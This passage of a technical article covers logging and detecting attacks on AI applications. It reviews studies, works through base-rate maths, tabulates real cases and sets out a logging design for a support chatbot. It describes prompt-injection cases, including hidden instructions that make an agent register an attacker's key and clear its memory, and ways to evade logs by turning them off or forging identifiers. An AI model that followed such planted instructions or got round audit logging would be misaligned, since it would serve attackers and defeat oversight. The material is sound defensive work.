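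A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Such a program is the better choice for questions of this kind. A developer can make these questions answerable by saving the table with the log, which takes little space. The study doesn't show how often real logs lack such a table, because the researchers removed it themselves.

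Anand and colleagues tested models on downstream records instead, giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller models the audit logs of Linux and Windows machines in 51 scenarios. The attacks were conventional rather than prompt injections. The logs were too long for some models' context windows, so the researchers split them into chunks (400 lines each for the more compact format).

In one test, the models had to decide whether an alert was a real attack, using public logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. All five models detected all five attacks. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless log chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Unusual file names and large amounts of activity seemed to set off many of the false alarms.

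Gemini's perfect detection score means little, because one flagged chunk was enough for an attack to count as detected, and the shortest of the five attack logs filled three chunks. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would detect a three-chunk attack 99% of the time. GPT-5's result is better, but if each harmless chunk has an 8% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a harmless log of ten chunks still has a better than even chance of causing an alert.

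The models did best at detecting data theft. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini found both thefts in the DARPA logs with no false alarms. The models did worst at detecting an intruder's moves from one machine to another, and the best model found only seven of 19. When a model identified an attack correctly, its explanation was usually accurate.

Fixed rules had the opposite weakness in *From Noise to Signal* (2026), which compared them with models on the same logs from individual computers. Wazuh, a security monitoring tool that applied the rules, detected only 16 of 51 anomalous scenarios and raised one false alarm. A Llama model detected 45 and raised two false alarms.

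Kim, Kim and Min found that instructions injected into log text could change the verdict of a model reading the logs.

### What Chernyshev's two studies did not test

The 2025 study examined whether an attack had compromised an agent's task, but neither study appears to have checked the effect on downstream systems, such as whether a table was deleted. In the 2024 experiment, a model could correctly label a request to delete a table as an incident even if the database had refused the query. That definition of an incident is reasonable for a study of detection, but a shop would need to restore the table from a backup if it had been deleted, and perhaps only block an account if the query had been refused.

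The studies also did not test downstream logs on the same attacks. For deleted tables, the models might have done worse than a one-line rule on the database log, which would catch every successful deletion by the chatbot's account with almost no false alarms. For a user who reads someone else's record through a valid query, the invocation log would probably do better, because the suspicious part is in the prompt. A useful experiment would run both kinds of attack once, save all the logs, and compare the detectors on each log.

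Neither study used a realistic rate of attacks. Researchers need many attacks in a test to measure recall, but in a working application almost every prompt is harmless. Real cases can also be harder to label. Using fixed rules, Yun and colleagues could not determine whether 277 of 694 runs of their simulated bank agent were incidents.

### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

The rate of attacks has a very large effect on precision. Suppose a log contains A attacks and N harmless prompts. If a detector has recall R and flags a fraction F of the harmless prompts, then:

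precision = (R × A) / (R × A + F × N)

In an example with invented numbers, a shop's log contains 1,000,000 prompts, of which 20 are attacks. A model that classifies the prompts with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 19 of the attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts. Only about one in 527 of the analyst's alerts is an attack.

If each question is one prompt, the shop would take 100 days to receive a million prompts at 10,000 questions a day. The model would therefore produce about 100 alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take the analyst more than eight hours a day. The analyst would find only about one attack every five days and would soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

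Suppose a downstream rule, such as an alert on reads of unexpected tables, catches 15 of the same 20 attacks and raises 30 false alarms. One in three of its alerts is a real attack, and checking all 45 would take less than four hours over the 100 days. But the rule misses five attacks, four more than the model. The missed attacks could include thefts from tables that the assistant normally reads, or injections that only change its answer.

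The following table adds the same model's results on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.

| | Model on a balanced test | Model on the shop's log | Downstream rule on the shop's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 500 | 999,980 | 999,980 |
| Attacks found | 475 | 19 | 15 |
| Attacks missed | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | About 10,000 | 30 |
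| Precision | 99% | 0.19% | 33% |

The model is equally good in both cases, but its precision falls from 99% to 0.19% because attacks are much rarer in the shop's log. High scores on standard datasets can mislead in the same way. *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning* (Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.99 on a collection of web requests, using only four examples in the prompt. F1 combines precision and recall, so it also depends on how common attacks are in the test.

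To match the downstream rule's precision while still finding 19 attacks, the model could raise only 38 false alarms in a million prompts, a rate about 260 times lower than 1%. A current model may be able to do this, but a small test can't show it. In *From Noise to Signal*, the Llama model raised two false alarms in 24 normal scenarios, a rate of 8.3%. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. Measuring a rate of 38 in a million would require hundreds of thousands of harmless prompts, which a shop could take from its own log if its privacy rules allowed.

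The shop could also have another model recheck the 10,019 alerts. If that model had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 18 attacks and 100 false alarms would remain. However, different models can make the same mistakes. In 11 of Yun and colleagues' 64 cases, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

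### Starting from a known event

False alarms are much less of a problem when an investigator already has a suspicious event and uses the log to explain it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from one anomalous tool call, such as a file deletion, and goes back to the last user request before it. The system then compares the tool calls in between with what the user had authorised, and traces the unauthorised ones to the web page, e-mail or other source that contained the injection.

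In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. Hidden instructions on the release page make the agent register the attacker's access key and later clear its memory, while continuing the upload. An investigator who noticed only the cleared memory could use the reconstructed chain to find the key and revoke it.

The researchers mixed logs of successful attacks with 1,800 harmless user requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer identified the tool call that introduced the injection in 94.17% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 95% recall in the invented example, because AgentTracer was given a suspicious call to start from, which a downstream alert could supply in practice.

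AgentTracer also needs records of the agent's reasoning, which an invocation log may not contain. It does not cover injections that cause no tool call, such as the planted job listing that made a chatbot tell users there were no jobs. For those attacks, an investigator may have no suspicious downstream event to start from and would have to search the text.

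## What the cases have in common and how to design detection around them

It is more practical to work out which log store could trigger the first alert for each kind of attack, and which stores an investigator would then need to explain the attack, than to have a model search every conversation. With a model searching every conversation for attacks, the kitchen-appliance shop could easily get 100 alerts a day, nearly all of them false.

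### The cases and the stores

The table below compares 13 of the cases. "First alert" marks the store where a practical rule could have raised the first alert. "Supporting" means the store would have helped confirm or explain the incident. "Nothing" means the store would have had no entry, or only entries that looked like ordinary use.

The call record column covers CloudTrail, usage reports and Microsoft's audit record for Copilot. The text column covers invocation logs and conversations that the provider stores. The table assumes that the affected organisation had turned on every log store available to it and set those stores to record content. In the last row, the call record and the text belonged to Anthropic. Most of the cases were demonstrations with no defender watching, so the marks are judgements about what a detection rule could have done.

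| Case | Application trace | Call record | Text of the model call | Database log | Process log | Browser or network log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot deletes a table (2023) | Supporting | Nothing | Supporting | First alert | Nothing | Nothing |
| User poses as another user (2023) | First alert | Nothing | Supporting | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Planted job listing causes a false answer (2023) | Supporting | Nothing | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
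| Supabase tokens | Supporting | Nothing | Supporting | First alert | Nothing | Nothing |
| MathGPT's exposed key | First alert | Nothing | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nx packages | Supporting | Nothing | Supporting | Nothing | First alert | Supporting |
| EchoLeak | Nothing | Supporting | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Supporting |
| SearchLeak | Nothing | Supporting | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | First alert |
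| Comet calendar invitation | Nothing | Nothing | Supporting | Nothing | Supporting | First alert |
| Stolen server role on Bedrock | Nothing | First alert | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| LLMjacking | Nothing | First alert | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| ShadowLeak | Nothing | Nothing | Supporting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Nothing | Supporting | First alert | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |

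Downstream records give the first alert in five cases because they record effects that a simple rule can recognise, such as a deleted table or an unfamiliar domain. The text of the model call would help in all 13 cases because it contains the instructions, but it gives the first alert only in the espionage campaign. CloudTrail and similar records show who called the model and how much they used it. That is enough to detect stolen access, but it reveals very little about attacks that pass through the application, because those calls come from the usual role.

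These counts don't show how common each kind of attack is, because researchers mostly publish new attacks. A shop is far more likely to face a customer trying to see someone else's order than another attack like EchoLeak.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Three of the cases have no first alert. The planted job listing only changed a sentence on the screen, so no downstream system did anything unusual. The first sign might have been a complaint from an employer who wondered why nobody was applying. In EchoLeak, the request looked like ordinary Teams traffic, and in ShadowLeak, it never crossed the customer's network. A customer would probably have learned of either flaw from the news and could then search only the records it still had.

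In other cases the downstream record exists but looks normal. The query from the user who posed as someone else was valid SQL, and MathGPT printed its key without starting a new process. The blog post *triage agentjacking* describes the same difficulty with a hijacked coding agent, which does only what the developer is allowed to do. To detect this, an analyst needs the trace to compare the agent's actions with the task it was given.

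Keys stolen from another company are a further exception. In October 2026, a breach at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, may have exposed the model-provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026) reports that some users had unauthorised charges of up to $1,700. The misuse would have appeared in the providers' usage records but not on the users' own systems. A user who had created a separate key for OpenCode could have traced the leak there at once.

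### From a list of actions to a set of alerts

A team can list what its application is able to do, even though it cannot list every attack. The list should be based on the application's permissions, not its intended features. If the support assistant's database account can update the orders table, "changes an order" belongs on the list, even if the developer never meant the assistant to change orders.

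For each action, the team finds the store that records the action itself, rather than the model's request for it, and writes the alert there. The team then checks that some store keeps enough content to explain the alert, usually the user's login, the message and any documents the application retrieved. If no store records an action, the team has to start recording it or remove the permission to take it.

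For the shop, the result could look like this.

| What the assistant can do | Where to put the alert | What should set it off | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the database | PostgreSQL log with pgAudit | A table other than orders, products and returns, or an unusually large number of rows | Login, message and retrieved reviews in the trace |
| Show a customer an order | Application trace | An order whose owner is not the customer who logged in | The same |
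| Change the database | PostgreSQL log | Any attempt, since the account should be read-only | The same |
| Print a return label | Windows event 4688 with command lines | Any program other than the label script | The tool call in the trace |
| Contact outside services | Proxy log for the shop's servers | Any domain except the carrier's and AWS's | The tool call and the process that made the request |
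| Show a link or an image | Application trace, if the code checks addresses before display | An address outside the shop's own domain | The reply and the retrieved documents |
| Call a model | CloudTrail | An unfamiliar role, address, Region or model | Invocation log |
| Give a wrong answer | No store | No reliable rule; staff can review complaints | The full conversation |

The check in the second row is worth building early. Before the application passes a record from the orders table to the model, a few lines of code can compare the record's owner with the customer's login. The check can block the record as well as log the mismatch, and it doesn't need database auditing.

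This procedure works best for narrow applications, because the list would be endless for a coding agent that can run any command. For such an agent, the team can instead list what it most needs to protect, such as credential files and production databases, and put an alert on each.

Teams also need to test their alerts. Uber was one of several companies affected by a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor, and that Uber's alerts never fired. A team can try each action on its list once in a harmless form, using the application's real credentials from an unfamiliar address, and check whether anyone receives an alert.

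### Alerts on changes to logging settings

An intruder who turns off a log also disables every alert that depends on it. On AWS, changing the logging settings is itself a management event, so CloudTrail records it by default. The shop should have alerts for DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration and PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, which remove or redirect Bedrock's invocation log. It should also have alerts for StopLogging, DeleteTrail, UpdateTrail and PutEventSelectors, which change CloudTrail itself. PutEventSelectors is easy to overlook, but it changes which events a trail keeps, so an intruder can use it to drop data events while the trail appears to be running normally.

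A shop might change these settings a few times a year, so someone can check every alert by hand. The alert should run in a separate AWS account that receives copies of the log entries, because an intruder with administrator rights in the application's account could otherwise turn off the alert before changing the settings.

Other systems also record such changes. Windows writes event 1102 when someone clears the security log and event 4719 when someone changes the audit policy. PostgreSQL logs a line when it reloads its configuration with a changed setting, but a superuser can change logging for a single session without triggering that line. This is another reason not to connect the assistant as a superuser.

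Logs can also stop by accident, for example when a disk fills up or a monitoring server is unreachable. The shop can have a program send the assistant a message with an unusual phrase every morning and raise an alert if the phrase hasn't reached the invocation log within an hour.

### Carrying one identifier through every store

An alert in one log store is much more useful if the analyst can find the entries for the same request in the others. The usual method is a correlation identifier, a value that the application writes into every log entry for a request. OpenTelemetry already creates a trace identifier for each request, and the application can reuse it.

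The application creates the identifier when the web request arrives and saves it in the trace with the customer's number. It should ignore any identifier that the browser sends, since an attacker could copy someone else's. The application then passes the identifier on in four places:

- **Model calls.** It goes in Bedrock's requestMetadata field, which appears in the invocation log. The application should also save the request number that Bedrock returns, because that number leads to the CloudTrail entry.
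- **SQL queries.** The application adds the identifier as a comment, which PostgreSQL logs with the rest of the statement. Since the comment changes every time, the database driver may be unable to reuse prepared queries, which costs a little speed.
- **Processes.** The application passes the identifier as a command-line argument. An environment variable is tidier, but event 4688 doesn't record those.
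- **Outgoing requests.** The identifier goes in a header. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to log it, and can remove it before the request leaves the company.

Only the application's code should write these values. If the model writes the SQL, an attacker could get it to add a comment with a false identifier, so the application has to strip the model's comments before adding its own. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment with a similar forgery, in which one planted line made a naive check of where text came from miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

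The end user's identity should stay available for as long as the service account's log entries. If the shop deletes traces after 30 days but keeps database logs for a year, the identifier in a two-month-old SQL comment can no longer be linked to a customer. A small table that maps each identifier to a customer number, kept as long as the database logs, solves this. At 100 bytes per question and 10,000 questions a day, it grows by less than 400 MB a year.

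For an indirect injection, the identifier leads to the victim's request, so the shop needs another link that leads to the attacker. When a customer submits a product review, the application can store the identifier of that web request with the review. It should also keep old versions of edited reviews and record in the trace which version the assistant read. An analyst can then get from the strange answer to the exact text and the account that posted it, even if the author has since replaced the review with a harmless one.

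### Five log lines from the support assistant

Suppose customer 4417 persuades the shop's assistant to print a return label for customer 5120's order. The label has customer 5120's name and address on it. The shop has not yet added the ownership check, but it logs reads. These invented entries and the identifier are shortened.

| Store | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log, in a custom format | 14:02:07 | Chat request, customer 4417, trace 7f3a91 |
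| Invocation log | 14:02:09 | Role support-assistant, trace 7f3a91, the customer's message, and a tool call for customer 5120's latest order |
| PostgreSQL log | 14:02:10 | Account assistant_ro, a query for customer 5120's latest order, trace 7f3a91 |
| Windows event 4688 | 14:02:12 | Account svc-labels, the label script for order 88213, trace 7f3a91 |
| Proxy log | 14:02:13 | Label server, successful request to the carrier, trace 7f3a91 |

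An analyst who searches for 7f3a91 gets all five lines. The first identifies the customer, and the second contains the message that caused the problem. The third shows that the application ran the query. The last two show that the script started and that the carrier accepted its request, so a label with the address on it probably exists. The customer number in the SQL differs from the one in the web server log, which could have set off an alert within seconds.

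Without the identifier, the analyst has to match the lines by time and content. At 10,000 questions a day, a request that takes six seconds overlaps with one or two others on average, and more in the evening. Suppose customer 5120 was also in the chat at 14:02, asking about the same kettle. The web server log would then have two chat requests a second apart, and the invocation log would have two conversations from the same role and address. If customer 4417 claimed to be customer 5120, both conversations would appear to come from customer 5120.

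The remaining lines make this worse. The database line shows the shared service account looking up customer 5120's order while customer 5120 was online, as expected. The process line contains an order number that also belongs to customer 5120, and the proxy line doesn't identify a customer. The obvious conclusion is that customer 5120 printed a label for their own order. If customer 5120 later complained that a stranger had their address, the shop's logs would seem to contradict them.

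The loss does less damage when only one log lacks the identifier. If it were missing only from the process log, the analyst could still match entries by order number and time. A team that can't add the identifier everywhere at once should therefore start with the logs of model calls and database queries, where every customer's entries appear under the same account.

### The risks of storing everything

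There are good reasons not to keep the full text of every request, even though all of this seems to favour it. People tell a support assistant about illnesses, divorces and money problems, often to explain why they need a refund. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the shop also has to consider the copies in its logs. Correlation identifiers make those copies easier to find, but they also make a stolen log more revealing.

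Cost is a smaller problem for a text chatbot. Even if its prompts were very long and totaled 45 GB a month, the shop would pay about $23 to load them into a searchable log, at an assumed 50 cents per gigabyte. Agents that work with screenshots need far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving the screenshots from a thousand steps takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

The strongest objection to storing traces is that they attract thieves, or at least end up in their hands. Warp makes a development environment in which AI agents write code and run commands. On Friday 23 October 2026, it noticed an attack on a vendor in its infrastructure, according to *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026). The attack exposed logs of agents' decisions and users' telemetry. In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd,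 said that Warp had detected the operation within hours and that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people.

Warp did not say whether the logs contained source code, prompts or credentials. Warp stated in documentation from before the breach that it redacted secrets in all AI interactions, so there may have been few credentials to steal, but outsiders can't check how well the redaction worked. Warp's *Security overview* tells customers they can turn telemetry off, but Antipov points out that Warp stores cloud conversations and agent runs separately, so turning it off would not have removed everything.

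A breach at Cursor, the maker of the code editor, shows more clearly what a thief can do with old traces. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained the key and copied data from the bucket. A small number of traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker found more credentials there and used one to place a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace on 29 October. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

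Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the stolen data and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. So a few unredacted credentials in a limited set of old traces were enough to cause a much wider incident.

Notion, which makes a note-taking and documents application, was also a Fireworks customer. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to anyone. That is good for the people who wrote them, but it makes it hard to know whom to warn. In November, Fireworks told customers about its second breach in weeks, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

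Developers can also leak local records themselves. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command to a file, including any password the command contains. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials from such files in public GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

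### What each safeguard costs an investigator

Redaction removes secrets and personal details before the application saves the text. It should always remove passwords and keys, because an investigator rarely needs their values. Personal details are harder to decide on, because an investigator may need them. If the assistant gives away an address and the log contains only "[address]", the shop knows that a leak occurred but not whom to notify.

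The shop can instead replace each detail with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the detail and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an analyst can find every conversation that contained that address. A hash made without a key gives a six-digit order number almost no protection, because a thief can hash all million possible numbers in about a second and look up the match.

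Short retention limits how much a thief can take. A 90-day limit would have removed most of the traces stolen from Cursor, although Cursor was keeping them for training, not investigations. But short retention also means the shop loses evidence of any attack it discovers late. It can reduce this loss by copying a request's full records to a separate store whenever an alert goes off, and by keeping small records without text for a year. It would still lose the text of attacks that set off no alert, such as EchoLeak, when the retention limit passed.

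Another option is to separate the audit record from the text. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the main log has short entries with identifiers, labels for where content came from, and hashes of the text. Each entry points to the full text, which is kept in a store that few people can open. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so later changes or deletions can be detected. The entries averaged 524 bytes. If each of the shop's questions produced ten entries, the log would grow by about 1.6 GB a month.

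The researchers tested this on 240 simulated agent runs. Half were harmless, and the rest contained planted faults, such as injected instructions with a false source or an old approval that the agent reused. They compared their entries with OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of tool calls alone.

| Log format | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 28 | 42 |
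| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Their entries, with fixed rules | 110 | 0 |
| Their entries, with model-based checks as well | 118 | 0 |

The last two rows probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the entries to record them. The first two rows are more informative. A log of tool calls can't show that an agent's memory had lost a user's restriction, or that an approval had already served its purpose.

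Once the text a model received is gone, its hash can only confirm that a suspected text matches it exactly. It can't reveal an unknown text, and changing a single comma produces a different hash.

Randomly sampling conversations saves space and protects privacy, but it will probably miss the one the shop needs. It makes more sense to store every conversation for a day or two, then keep those with failed tool calls, blocked content or an alert, along with a small random sample of the rest. The shop would then keep the record of an attack that looked normal only if the sample happened to include it.

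Restricting access preserves all the evidence but makes it slower to reach. A night-shift analyst may have to wait until morning for someone to approve access to a conversation. Permissions also don't stop a thief who has a valid key. Cursor's bucket was read-only, which prevented changes but not copying. Cursor has since extended network restrictions so that credentials don't work outside their intended location, and David gives similar advice about every key a company shares with a vendor.

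### A minimum setup and a fuller one

For a shop with one or two developers, the following would cover most of the likely attacks without much ongoing work:

- Give the assistant its own read-only database account, limited to the tables it needs. PostgreSQL's default log then records refused queries, and any of these should raise an alert.
- Check in code that every order belongs to the customer who is asking, and record each mismatch.
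- Create a trace identifier for each request and put it in the application trace, the model calls and the SQL.
- Set up a CloudTrail trail, with alerts for changes to logging and for model calls from an unexpected role, address or Region.
- Turn on invocation logging in the Region the assistant uses, redact what the application can before it calls the model, and delete the text after 30 days. Block Bedrock in other Regions, and block the bedrock-mantle endpoint, which invocation logging does not cover.
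- Allow the chat page to load images only from the shop's own domain.
- Send the daily test message.

The redaction has to happen before the call because Bedrock logs whatever it receives. The assistant needs an address to print a label, so the invocation log will always contain some personal data. The 30 days are a compromise, and a shop that usually discovers problems late might choose 60.

This setup would miss a planted review that only changes the assistant's answers, and it would record little about what the label script did. It would also miss a leak through a trusted service such as Teams.

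A larger company, or one whose agents can spend money or change production systems, should add pgAudit on sensitive tables with row counts, endpoint sensors that cover Macs and containers, and a proxy that can decrypt traffic from the servers that run agents. CloudTrail data events cost little and would cover knowledge bases, agents and guardrails. The logs should go to a separate account, with the text in its own store and a record of everyone who opens it.

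Such a company also has enough staff to compare agents' actions with their tasks. Uber's ADR is one tool for this. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, its sensor collects prompts, tool calls, reasoning traces and details of how commands ran, and passes them to a two-tier detector. Presumably, a quick first check can decide which sessions need a slower one. The sensor's records would need the same protection as the Cursor traces, because an agent that regularly works with passwords will leave some in its traces.
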